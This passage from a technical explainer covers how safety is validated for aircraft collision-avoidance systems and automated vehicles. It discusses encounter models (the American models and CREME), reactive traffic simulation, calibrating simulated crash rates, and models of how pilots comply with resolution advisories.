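1. It draws an altitude layer, then an airspace class given that layer, and so on until all sixteen variables have a bin.
2. It picks a number at random within each bin. For vertical rates and turn rates, a bin that contains zero becomes exactly zero, so an aircraft drifting up at 300 ft per minute in the recordings is level in the simulation.
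3. It draws new bins for the vertical rates and turn rates every second. While a value stays in the same bin, the simulator redraws the exact number about once every 20 seconds for vertical rates and once every 12 for turn rates.
4. It feeds these values into a model of aircraft motion, which produces a separate path for each aircraft.
5. It rotates and shifts the two paths so that the aircraft reach their closest approach at the right time, with the angle and the miss distances drawn in the first step.

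Aircraft on nearly parallel paths may already be close at the start. When this happens, the simulator extends both paths backwards without turns, so the controller has time to detect the danger.

This construction largely fixes the number of near mid-air collisions without the system before the simulation starts. Nearly all of them come from the smallest bins for horizontal and vertical miss distance, and about 82% of the encounters in that corner qualify because the horizontal limit of 500 ft is 0.082 nautical miles. With the American probability of 0.0030 given earlier, the entire denominator of the risk ratio would rest on about 1,200 of the 411,867 recorded encounters. That is a small sample to cover five altitude layers and many combinations of speed and vertical rate.

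### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

Air traffic control has often intervened before a collision-avoidance system becomes involved, for example by telling one aircraft to turn or both to level off, so the movements of the two aircraft are related. A *correlated* model represents this by sampling both aircraft jointly from one network. The American version covers encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is receiving air traffic control services. Transponder codes identify the aircraft receiving these services, because American pilots who fly by sight without them normally set the code to 1200.

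An *uncorrelated* model covers encounters in which neither aircraft is receiving air traffic services, or one has no transponder. It assumes that the aircraft meet by chance, so the simulator draws a path for each one separately. Such a model can learn from ordinary flights, without any recorded encounters, and so it needs much less radar data. But pilots who follow the same coastline or join the same airfield circuit are not moving independently, and drawing their paths separately can give the wrong mix of angles and speeds.

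Aircraft without transponders are also hard to model, because most radars cannot measure their altitude. Kochenderfer and colleagues used aircraft with transponder code 1200 as stand-ins, since these are mostly small aircraft that fly low and manoeuvre often. Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues (2013), in *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, kept this approach and added data from Alaska, offshore areas and islands. The stand-ins do not represent most gliders or balloons. For these and other unconventional aircraft, the 2009 team collected more than 96,000 tracks, many of them satellite-navigation recordings that pilots had uploaded to websites, and built nine separate models, including one for skydivers. Many of the pilots were competing, so their flights may not be typical, and the tracks do not show how crowded the airspace is.

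The amount of data has grown greatly since the MITRE Corporation's 1980s model, which used data from 12 radar sites and described only vertical motion.

| Model | Period of the data | Flight hours | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| American correlated, version 1 | December 2007 – August 2008 | 24 million | 411,867 encounters |
| American uncorrelated, version 1 | two weeks in 2007 and 2008 | 74,000 | ordinary tracks |
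| American uncorrelated, version 2 | four weeks in 2010 | 295,000 | 2.3 million tracks |
| European, before CREME | 2007–2008 | 1.3 million | 2,154 encounters |
| CREME, safety version | 2015–2018 | 12 million | about 23,500 encounters |

### CREME, the European model

CREME is EUROCONTROL's adaptation of the American correlated model, and the European validation of ACAS Xa used it. Dean and colleagues fitted it to radar data from air traffic organisations covering nine countries. The safety version in the table uses only encounters in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile of each other horizontally and at least a traffic advisory was likely. A second version, with 381,530 encounters, is for studying how often a system alerts.

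Several changes make the encounters more realistic. Each aircraft belongs to a performance class, such as heavy jets or light turboprops, which limits how fast it can fly, climb and turn. The model also records whether each aircraft is under air traffic control. A new variable in the dynamic network represents the vertical distance to the nearest standard flight level, so that aircraft tend to slow their climb as they approach one. This partly makes up for the model's lack of memory. The generated encounters still contained fewer level-offs than the real ones, and level-offs cause a significant share of resolution advisories. Dean and colleagues suspect that the lack of synchronisation between the two simulated aircraft contributes to a shortage of such advisories.

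To get more dangerous encounters for the safety version, the team moved every encounter with a horizontal miss below half a nautical mile into the bin below 500 ft, reasoning that only luck had kept those aircraft further apart. That greatly raises the number of near mid-air collisions, so the result cannot be used as an hourly rate without correction. The risk ratio is still valid if aircraft behave the same way vertically whether they pass 300 ft or 2,500 ft apart horizontally. The American data give some reason to doubt this. Most of the encounters that passed within 100 to 200 ft horizontally were more than 500 ft apart vertically, which suggests that some pilots fly close in one dimension because they are safe in the other.

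CREME generates only pairs of aircraft. According to *CAFÉ evaluator*, a description of EUROCONTROL's simulation tools, a separate model combines recorded pairs into encounters with several aircraft.

### Removing the advisories already in the recordings

Many of the recorded aircraft carried TCAS, and some of their manoeuvres were responses to it, but an encounter model should describe what would have happened without any such system. Suppose two aircraft converge at the same altitude, one climbs on a TCAS advisory, and they pass 600 ft apart. A model trained on the unchanged track learns that an aircraft in that position climbs of its own accord. The simulated run without the system then ends safely, so the encounter is not counted in the denominator of the risk ratio. The dangerous encounters that remain are more likely to be those that TCAS or the crew failed to resolve, which could make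 a similar system look worse than it is.

Kochenderfer and colleagues left these responses in because their radar data did not show which aircraft had TCAS or which manoeuvres were responses to it. They also had far too many encounters to edit by hand, as some earlier modellers had done. They expected little bias, partly because American crews responded to relatively few advisories and partly because crews were likely to avoid each other by sight anyway. But the low response rate is an average over all alerts, many of them harmless. Crews may respond more often when the danger is real, and those encounters matter most for the risk ratio.

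The European team had better information, because TCAS can send a message to the ground when it issues a resolution advisory. Where a recording contained such a message, Dean and colleagues used an algorithm to remove the pilot's response. Any such algorithm has to replace the response with a flight path that nobody observed. The simplest choice is to continue the aircraft's motion from before the advisory, but this fails if the crew was about to level off. For example, an aircraft climbing to an assigned altitude 1,000 ft below another aircraft might get an advisory shortly before it levels off. If the reconstructed path keeps climbing, it can pass through the other aircraft's altitude and turn a safe encounter into a near mid-air collision.

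The model still includes responses without a recorded message. It also includes manoeuvres that air traffic control ordered, which is correct because they are part of normal operation, and manoeuvres that pilots made after seeing the other aircraft. If the simulator has its own model of pilots looking out of the window, as Lincoln Laboratory's does, an assessment that uses both models can count the protection from visual avoidance twice.

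### Drones, air ambulances and air taxis

Remotely piloted aircraft had hardly flown, so Dean and colleagues had no real encounters to learn from and built the drone version of CREME on their own assumptions instead. They divided drones into three classes by engine type, each with its own performance limits, and wrote four loitering patterns, including a racetrack with one-minute legs and a back-and-forth sweep with two-minute legs. They assumed that drones get into dangerous encounters in the same ways as piloted aircraft. They also applied manoeuvre frequencies from close encounters to a simulation that starts four minutes before the closest approach.

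Lincoln Laboratory took another approach for Global Hawk, a large American military drone. The analyst specifies how the drone flies and samples only the other aircraft's behaviour from the learned network, given the drone's altitude, speed and other values. Sampling a complete encounter and then overwriting the drone's airspeed would be wrong, because slow aircraft tend to fly at different altitudes and meet different traffic than fast ones. Sampling complete encounters until one matches the specified values is correct, but it becomes very slow as more values are fixed. The other aircraft's behaviour still comes from encounters between piloted aircraft, so it may be wrong if air traffic control handles drones differently.

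Both correlated models leave out encounters below 1,000 ft above the ground, where small drones and air-ambulance helicopters do much of their flying. CREME also has no helicopter class, so an air ambulance presumably falls into a catch-all class without performance limits. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes separate models for recreational drones and for urban air mobility (short passenger flights over cities), which the laboratory developed with Stanford University. The laboratory requires its encounter models to use operational data, but air taxis have made few flights to record.

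Where data are missing, Weinert and colleagues suggest building a model by hand from typical flight paths and performance limits, or borrowing from a model of similar traffic. The probabilities in such a model are not based on counts of the real traffic, and running more simulations does not reduce their uncertainty. Analysts can at least repeat the assessment with other plausible values to see how much the failure rate changes.

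## Learning road users that react to the vehicle under test

An aircraft encounter model can sample both flight paths before the test begins. But road users constantly adjust to one another, so a traffic simulator has to compute every other road user's next move at each step, taking into account what the vehicle under test has just done.

Road users replayed from logs cannot react to the vehicle under test, and they become less useful the longer a test runs. Replayed cars run into the vehicle if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, and they give way to it where the log had it, even when it is somewhere else.

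Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the rules of a public competition run by the driverless-taxi company, requires each simulated step to split into two parts:

*p*(next step | past) = π(tested vehicle's move | past) · *p*(everyone else's moves | past)

The controller and the road-user models can each respond to everything that has happened so far, but not to the move the other is making at that moment. Testers can therefore install a new version of the controller and keep the same road-user models. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, call running a model with this kind of feedback closed-loop use. In open-loop use, a model produces a fixed trajectory from the first observation and gets no feedback.

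### Car-following rules, Markov models and motion tokens

The simplest reactive counterpart follows a hand-written rule. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for following another car, the driver's acceleration is

*a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*d*/*s*)²], where *d* = *d*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the preferred speed, *s* the gap to the car in front and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap closes. The desired gap *d* depends on a minimum gap *d*₀, a preferred time gap *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and a comfortable braking rate *b*. Suppose a driver with a preferred speed of 20 m/s is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 m behind another car, with *d*₀ = 2 m, *T* = 1.5 s, *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s². If the car in front is also travelling at 15 m/s, the driver slows at about 0.3 m/s². If it is travelling at 10 m/s, the driver brakes at about 3.5 m/s².

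Rules like this one reproduce the overall flow of traffic well, but Rahmani and colleagues note that they don't capture the variety of individual behaviour well. A driver who always follows the rule also almost never hits the car in front, so a simulation full of such drivers has hardly any of the ordinary crashes that human drivers cause.

A Markov model learns the reactions from data instead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for the University of Michigan's simulated traffic. Like the aircraft model's second network, it gives the probability of each next move in the current state, but here the state includes the vehicle under test, so the simulated road users respond to it. The simplest such model is a table of how often recorded drivers braked, held their speed or accelerated at each combination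 of speed, gap and closing speed. Some simulated drivers will then follow too closely because some recorded drivers did. The table can include only a few quantities before most of its cells are empty, and its probabilities don't depend on anything outside the current state.

Neural sequence models can take in many inputs, including the map, the traffic signals and the recent tracks of everyone nearby. Many of them work like language models, with short pieces of motion in place of words. As Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, the network gives a probability to every *motion token* in a fixed vocabulary at each step. The simulator draws one token for each road user and moves everyone accordingly, and the new scene becomes the next input. SMART, a widely used model of this type, uses tokens half a second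 long, so a road user moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m before the model can choose its next motion. *RLFTSim* (2026), which builds on SMART, lists the token length as a possible weakness in fast-changing traffic.

### Training one step at a time, running for minutes

*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) presents Enactor, which models vehicles at signalised intersections and illustrates the difference between training and use. The network receives each vehicle's recent motion, its neighbours, the lane geometry, the traffic signal and the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. It outputs a probability distribution over the vehicle's speed and heading a tenth of a second later, built from several bell curves.

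Training adjusts the network to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. The penalty for each step is

−log *q*(recorded next move | recorded past)

where *q* is the probability the network assigned. In a token model, giving the recorded token a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. The network is always predicting from a past that really happened.

In a simulation there is no recorded past after the first moments. The simulator draws a speed *v* and a heading α from the network's distribution and moves the vehicle:

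*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *v* · Δ*t* · cos α,  *y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *v* · Δ*t* · sin α

The simulator then feeds the new position back into the network. Suppose the network runs ten times a second and each step turns the car a tenth of a degree too far left, adding to the heading error from the step before. At 10 m/s, the car is 9 cm off course after one second, an error that would hardly show up in a test of single steps. After eight seconds, its heading is off by 8 degrees and its position by 5.6 m, more than the width of a lane. Errors in random directions would partly cancel and grow more slowly. But once the car is straddling two lanes, the network is in a situation that is rare in its training data, so its next predictions are likely to be worse. Other simulated drivers then swerve or brake for the misplaced car, which spreads the error to their paths.

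Ranjan and colleagues reduce this drift by training Enactor partly on its own output. Early in training, the network's input contains only recorded past steps. The training program then replaces more and more of those steps with the network's own samples, so that the network learns to recover from its mistakes. In a closed-loop test of 4,000 seconds at one intersection, Enactor's vehicles ran 5 red lights, compared with at least 169 for an earlier neural model. Enactor was less successful at reproducing how closely vehicles approach one another, which Ranjan and colleagues call the main open problem.

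The 4,000-second test shows that the model is stable, but it is weak evidence that Enactor drives like a person, because the traffic it had to imitate came from SUMO, a conventional simulator with hand-written rules. On camera recordings of real traffic, Ranjan and colleagues could only check predictions over single passes, where Enactor predicted more accurately than assuming constant velocity at 2, 5 and 10 seconds. A recording cannot show what the drivers would have done if somebody else had behaved differently.

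Recordings also omit some of the reasons for drivers' actions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car cannot see. In the log, the driver stops for no apparent reason, and a model trained on it may learn that drivers sometimes do this. Such a model can predict the log well and still produce abnormal stops and unsafe interactions when it runs by itself.

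### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the most prominent public comparison of these models. Entrants get one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Since only one future was recorded, the score measures how probable it is under the distribution of simulated futures.

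The current version compares ten features:

- *motion*: speed, acceleration, and the turning equivalents of both;
- *interaction*: whether a road user collides, the distance to the nearest object, and the time to collision;
- *map*: whether a road user leaves the road, the distance to the road's edge, and whether a vehicle runs a red light.

For each feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and finds the bin that contains the recorded value. If that bin holds a quarter of the simulated speeds, the likelihood of the recorded speed is 0.25. The final score is a weighted average of these likelihoods over all features, and higher is better.

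*RLFTSim* reports 0.7867 on the test set, just ahead of TrajTok (0.7861) and CAT-K (0.7856). *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists another model, SMART-R1, at 0.7855. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026 but the leaderboard remains open, so newer entries may have overtaken these. Scores for older models are harder to compare because *RLFTSim* gave entries from before 2025 full marks for obeying traffic lights, which their original scores did not include. This probably explains why it lists VBD at 0.7375, while *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* gives 0.7200.

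The leading models may be close to the limit of what the score can measure. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse scored 32 copies of the recorded future on a subset of scenes without collisions or off-road events and got only 0.820. Random driving scored 0.454. *RLFTSim* used the score as a training reward, which raised its version of SMART from 0.7824 to 0.7867. A high score is weaker evidence of realism when developers have trained the model to obtain it.

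Errors in the data cause another problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded tracks and an off-road event in 16.3%. Nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, because the data show normal driving. She also scored a driver that copies the recorded tracks exactly, except that it never collides or leaves the road. It got 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Training a model to score higher can therefore teach it to reproduce labelling errors.

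### Ordinary driving and the frequency of crashes

A model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still have the wrong crash rate, which is the bigger problem for safety validation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for human drivers in Michigan, or one crash in about 333,000 miles. A car at 30 mph covers a fifteenth of a mile in eight seconds, so at that rate about one eight-second simulated drive in five million should contain a crash.

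The realism score cannot detect crash frequencies this low. According to Cornelisse, the collision feature carries a quarter of the score's weight. If a model crashed a thousand times too often, one drive in 5,000 would contain a crash, and the score would fall by about 0.00005. This is less than the standard error of about 0.0003 that *RLFTSim* reports for its own score.

Actual models can be much further off than that. Wang and colleagues measured a realism score of 0.763 and a collision rate of 5.5% for SMART. Some of these collisions are probably artefacts, given how many collisions appear in the recordings. But if even one percentage point were genuine, that rate would be about 50,000 times the human rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART scored higher on realism than models that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves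 (0.755 against 0.725), even though it collided more often.

More training on the same kind of recordings is unlikely to solve this. Waymo's motion dataset has more than 480,000 nine-second scenes, or about 1,200 hours. If every scene had ten cars moving at 30 mph, the dataset would cover 360,000 vehicle miles and contain about one crash. Training a model to predict the next step gives that crash no more weight than any other few seconds of driving. Crashes in the simulation then come mostly from the model's faults, such as drifting out of a lane, which may not resemble human mistakes.

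Wang and colleagues cut collisions by 31.2% by adding a second network that scores each candidate move and steers the simulator away from unreasonable ones. However, the method is not designed to match the human crash rate, so a strong enough correction would make the simulated drivers safer than real ones.

The rate matters because many of the crashes that a controller has to avoid start with somebody else's mistake. For those crashes,

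crashes per mile = Σ (mistakes of type *i* per mile) · *P*(crash | mistake *i*, controller)

We can measure the second factor by running the controller in simulation. The first factor has to come from the model of the other drivers, and if it is ten times too high, the result will also be ten times too high.

### Adding human error and matching the crash records

Liu and colleagues deliberately add mistakes to the traffic model and adjust how often they occur until the simulated crashes match real ones. They start from a survey of American crashes that attributes 41% to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to decision errors, 11% to errors in handling the vehicle and 7% to sleep and similar causes.

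1. Fit the Markov model to recorded driving, so that the counterparts behave normally most of the time.
2. At each time step, give every simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest neighbours for a certain time. A driver who overlooks a car in the next lane may cut in front of it, and one who overlooks an oncoming car may turn left across its path.
3. Give each type of error *i* a starting probability *p*ᵢ, and estimate its contribution *A*ₖᵢ to the frequency of each crash type *k*, based on studies of what causes crashes.
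4. Find a factor *I*ᵢ for each type of error that brings the predicted crash frequencies Σ *A*ₖᵢ *I*ᵢ as close as possible to the real frequencies *R*ₖ.
5. Multiply each *p*ᵢ by its factor, run the simulation again and repeat from step 4 until the crash frequencies settle.

Step 4 is a linear programme, meaning that both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear:

minimise Σ *t*ₖ, subject to −*t*ₖ ≤ Σ *A*ₖᵢ *I*ᵢ − *R*ₖ ≤ *t*ₖ and 0.5 < *I*ᵢ < 2

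The first constraint makes *t*ₖ at least as large as the absolute mismatch for crash type *k*, so minimising the sum of the *t*ₖ minimises the total mismatch. The second constraint prevents any error probability from more than doubling or falling by more than half in one round.

The following invented example has two errors and two crash types, with frequencies in crashes per million miles.

| Crash type | From overlooking the car ahead | From overlooking a crossing car | Simulated total | Real frequency |
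|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Angle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The simulation has the right number of rear-end crashes but too few angle crashes. An exact match would need a factor of 0.58 for overlooking the car ahead and 2.68 for overlooking a crossing car. The first error has to become rarer, even though the number of rear-end crashes is already right, because the second error also causes some of them. The factor of 2.68 is over the limit, so the best permitted choice is 0.75 and 2, which keeps rear-end crashes at 1.0 and raises angle crashes to about 1.08. If the crashes respond as predicted and the analyst updates the contributions, factors of 0.77 and 1.34 in the second round match both frequencies.

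The calculation assumes that the crash rate is proportional to the error probability. This is reasonable while errors are rare and one error is enough to cause a crash. If a crash needs two drivers to err independently at the same moment, doubling both probabilities roughly quadruples the rate. Liu and colleagues accept that proportionality holds only for small changes, so they limit the factors and rerun the simulation after each adjustment. Each rerun must also be long enough to count rare crashes. At the Michigan rate, observing 100 crashes takes about 33 million simulated miles, unless the simulation makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and then corrects for the increase.

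A second assumption is that overlooking a neighbour is an adequate stand-in for other mistakes. Overlooking represents inattention well. A driver who misjudges an oncoming car's speed can cause the same left-turn crash as one who overlooks the car, but may notice the mistake and brake. The driver who overlooked the car will not brake for it until the lapse ends. The two mistakes could cause equal numbers of crashes between human drivers and still test a controller very differently if it relies on others to help avoid a collision. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible scheme in the simulation platform that the Michigan team uses. Each hazardous behaviour has its own trigger and its own probability, which the team can calibrate to crash data. For example, the trigger for a rear-end conflict might be a vehicle less than 20 m ahead that is at least 5 m/s slower.

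Crash counts may also not be enough to identify the errors behind them. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones could lead to the same number of rear-end crashes, and if there are more types of error than types of crash, many sets of factors can fit the counts equally well. The linear programme will return one of these sets, even though the crash records don't support it over the others.

The real frequencies must also suit the simulated roads. Part II applies the method to a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test track, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. After calibration, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, within 3% of the Michigan figure, although it is debatable whether a match obtained by calibration counts as validation. If the Michigan figure is an average over all the state's roads, including motorways, it may be too low for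 a route with so many junctions. Liu and colleagues compared the mix of crash types with records from the city of Ann Arbor and found it similar. They had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at signals to compare with the simulation, so here they checked the crashes more thoroughly than the ordinary driving.

Finally, the method assumes that people make the same mistakes around an automated vehicle as around each other. The calibration has to rely on this assumption because nearly all the recorded crashes involve only human drivers. But a driver who expects the car ahead to go through a yellow light may be looking elsewhere when an automated car stops. Autoware, the driving software tested in this traffic, crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the human benchmark, a gap too large to be explained by modest errors from this assumption. For a controller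 about as safe as a human driver, though, such errors could determine which of the two looks safer.

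## Modelling how pilots respond to an advisory

TCAS II and ACAS Xa normally only advise a pilot, who has to fly the manoeuvre, whereas a driverless car carries out its own decisions. If the other aircraft also has a collision-avoidance system, its pilot gets an advisory at about the same time. The simulated risk ratio therefore depends on a model of what pilots do in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision.

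### The standard response

Most safety studies start from a standard pilot defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization. According to *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018), this pilot's behavior matches the response assumed in TCAS's logic. The pilot waits 5 seconds after the first resolution advisory, then accelerates at 0.25 *g* until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. If the system later changes its advice, the delay is 2.5 seconds, and the acceleration is 0.35 *g* if the new advisory reverses direction or requires a faster climb or descent.

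Suppose a level aircraft gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second, 25 seconds before the closest approach. The standard pilot takes 5 seconds to react and about 3 seconds to accelerate, and climbs about 460 ft by the closest approach, while a pilot who ignores the advisory stays level. Each extra second of delay reduces the climb by 25 ft. Halving the acceleration reduces it by about 40 ft, so moderate differences in how hard pilots pull matter less than a few seconds of hesitation.

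The standard delay is about right on average. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, cites onboard recordings of 79 advisories from four European airlines. Pilots took a mean of close to 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and most accelerations were below the standard. More seriously, the standard model assumes that pilots always comply, which one of the crews at Überlingen did not.

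### How often pilots comply

Estimates of compliance vary widely. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58%, the pilots did nothing or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), cites the same 38% from a EUROCONTROL study and puts opposite manoeuvres at 34%. Some of the pilots who didn't comply were probably just slow, because Drozdowski and Michalski found much better compliance 12 seconds after the advisory.

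EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) reports less non-compliance, at least by a method that puts weak responses in a separate category. In Stroeve's summary of the results for 1,176 advisories, pilots ignored or opposed 10% of first advisories, measured after 8 seconds, and 27% of those that ordered a climb or a descent. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the estimated share of advisories not followed was about 11%. The most common reason was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it.

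Pilots can sometimes ignore an advisory safely and within the rules. American crews may disregard one if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep safely clear of it, or if they believe that complying would endanger the flight. An analyst could find support for a compliance probability from about 40% to 90%, depending on the airspace and the definition of compliance.

### Predicting compliance from the encounter

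Londner and Moss studied the circumstances in which pilots comply with advisories. They used recordings from American radars, nearly all close to large airports, that also receive the messages TCAS sends when it issues a resolution advisory. They selected 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory ordered a climb or a descent. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 ft per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. The radars measured each aircraft only every 4.6 seconds, too infrequently to show the pilot's delay or the aircraft's acceleration.

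They then fitted a Bayesian network, the same kind of model that generates encounters, to eleven properties of the encounter and the advisory. Five of them predicted compliance directly. The three with the most influence were yes-or-no properties:

| Property | Compliance if yes | Compliance if no |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory reverses the aircraft's current climb or descent | 29% | 71% |
| The aircraft are approaching parallel runways | 45% | 62% |
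| The advisory is to climb rather than descend | 44% | 77% |

The other two were the aircraft's own vertical speed and its horizontal distance from the other aircraft. Compliance was lower at short range and was 56% overall.

Combinations of conditions gave more extreme results. Pilots followed only 4.4% of advisories to climb when they were descending at 500–1,000 ft per minute towards a parallel runway and the other aircraft was less than a nautical mile away. Climbing would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the crew could see.

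If the advisory in the same situation was to descend, compliance was 99.98%. But the aircraft was already descending faster than 400 ft per minute, so a pilot who ignored the advisory and carried on would also count as complying. Some of the apparent compliance therefore comes from the aircraft's existing motion.

Londner and Moss turned the network into a table of compliance probabilities and tested it on nearly four million encounters from the American correlated model. They compared it with a constant probability of 66%, the table's average over these encounters, so the two pilot models complied equally often overall and differed only in which encounters they complied in. Pilots who complied always used the standard delay and acceleration.

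The risk ratio was 21% higher with the table than with the constant when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. These figures cover only encounters in which the first advisory to change the flight path was a climb or a descent. Such encounters made up about 20% of all encounters, weighted by likelihood, but accounted for 88% of the NMAC risk without TCAS.

### Why an average can hide risk

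The following invented example has 1,000 encounters. An advisory always prevents an NMAC if the pilot follows it, but pilots comply slightly less often in the dangerous encounters.

| | Mild encounters | Dangerous encounters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of encounters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| NMACs without the system | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Actual compliance | 67% | 57% | 66% |
| NMACs if compliance were 66% everywhere | 3.1 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
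| NMACs with actual compliance | 3.0 | 21.5 | 24.5 |

Assuming constant compliance gives a risk ratio of 0.34, but the true value is 0.41, about 22% higher. Average compliance mostly reflects mild encounters because they are the most common, while most near mid-air collisions come from dangerous ones. When encounters are weighted by danger, average compliance is only about 59%.

With one equipped aircraft, the general rule is short. Let *n* be the probability of an NMAC if the pilot ignores the advisory, *b* the reduction if the pilot follows it, and *r* the probability of following it. Averaged over all encounters,

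NMAC probability = mean(*n*) − mean(*r*) · mean(*b*) − cov(*r*, *b*)

A constant compliance probability leaves out the last term, the covariance between compliance and benefit. If pilots comply least in the encounters where complying would help most, this covariance is negative and the constant understates the risk, whereas it overstates the risk if they comply most in those encounters.

The formula is exact, but it is less certain that the covariance is negative. Londner and Moss could not observe it directly because their recordings contain few encounters that would have ended in an NMAC without TCAS. They estimated compliance from mostly harmless recorded encounters and applied it to dangerous simulated encounters with the same five properties. In the simulated encounters where compliance would help most, the aircraft were typically flying level and head-on. The matching recordings were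 more varied, and in some of them the crews probably had the other aircraft in sight and could safely ignore the advisory. The same crews might respond much more often to a real threat.

A constant can also distort a comparison between controllers. Londner and Moss give the example of an encounter where climbing looks safer with a standard pilot, but pilots are more likely to obey an order to descend. A controller that accounted for this could be safer in service and still score worse in the simulation.

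### Varying sensors and pilots together

Even the Bayesian model determines only whether the pilot complies. *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator called CAVEAT, which also varies the pilot's timing and the sensor errors from run to run. CAVEAT is an agent-based model, which represents the pilots, aircraft and instruments as separate interacting parts.

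Stroeve used CAVEAT to compare TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa. He generated eight sets of 50,000 encounters. In four sets, every encounter would end in an NMAC without a collision-avoidance system, and in the other four none would. Within each group, one set had only straight paths, one had turns, one had changes in vertical speed and one had both. The two aircraft always had the same system and came closest to each other at an altitude of about 12,000 ft. He ran each encounter 20 times with new random errors, which gave a million runs per set.

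Earlier validation studies mostly ran each encounter once, without altimeter errors, and corrected the result afterwards. If the simulated aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and *d* feet apart vertically, the corrected probability of an NMAC is

*P*(NMAC) = Φ((100 − *d*)/σ) − Φ((−100 − *d*)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the two altimeters' combined error, about 76 ft in these encounters. A vertical miss of 200 ft then has a 9% chance of really being an NMAC, and a miss of 500 ft less than one in ten million.

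The correction assumes that a small altimeter error changes the miss distance by a small amount, but an error can also change the advisory. In one encounter between two descending aircraft, where only one pilot responded, TCAS told that pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft missed by 1,380 ft vertically. In another run of the same encounter, with different sensor errors, TCAS told the pilot to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft missed by 53 ft.

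In the three sets with enough NMACs to compare, the conventional estimates were 5–7% lower than the Monte Carlo estimates for TCAS II and 9–39% lower for ACAS Xa. The 39% figure is uncertain because that set's million runs produced only 66 NMACs, but the other two ACAS Xa figures, 9% and 17%, are based on more than 1,500 each. Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa using the conventional correction and so favoured decisions that look good under it. He did not test this explanation.

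He compared the standard pilot response with three alternatives. The first pilot always complies, but with a variable delay and acceleration. The other two have the same variation and a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory. One may respond differently to later advisories, while the "stubborn" one never changes course. The table gives the number of NMACs per 10,000 encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without the system. All the results include sensor errors.

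| Flight paths | System | Standard | Variable timing | May ignore, can reconsider | May ignore, stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | TCAS II | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12 | 111 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0 | 0 | 14 | 103 |
| Turns | TCAS II | 21 | 23 | 39 | 134 |
| | ACAS Xa | 0.5 | 3 | 31 | 119 |
| Vertical changes | TCAS II | 18 | 23 | 47 | 163 |
| | ACAS Xa | 16 | 21 | 43 | 154 |
| Both | TCAS II | 39 | 46 | 76 | 195 |
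| | ACAS Xa | 34 | 49 | 95 | 211 |

With the same pilots and flight paths, the two systems differ by at most 21 NMACs per 10,000 encounters. Replacing the standard pilots with stubborn ones adds 103 to 177. Stroeve therefore concludes that pilot response matters much more than the choice of system, although the size of the effect depends on the assumed 10%.

About 100 of those extra NMACs in each set occur because both pilots ignore their advisories, and no change to the advisory logic can prevent them. Conventional studies leave this case out. They take a weighted average of one simulation in which both pilots comply and another in which one of them does not. If each pilot independently ignores advisories with probability *q*, the full calculation is

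*P*(NMAC) = (1 − *q*)² · *P*(both comply) + 2*q*(1 − *q*) · *P*(one complies) + *q*² · *P*(neither complies)

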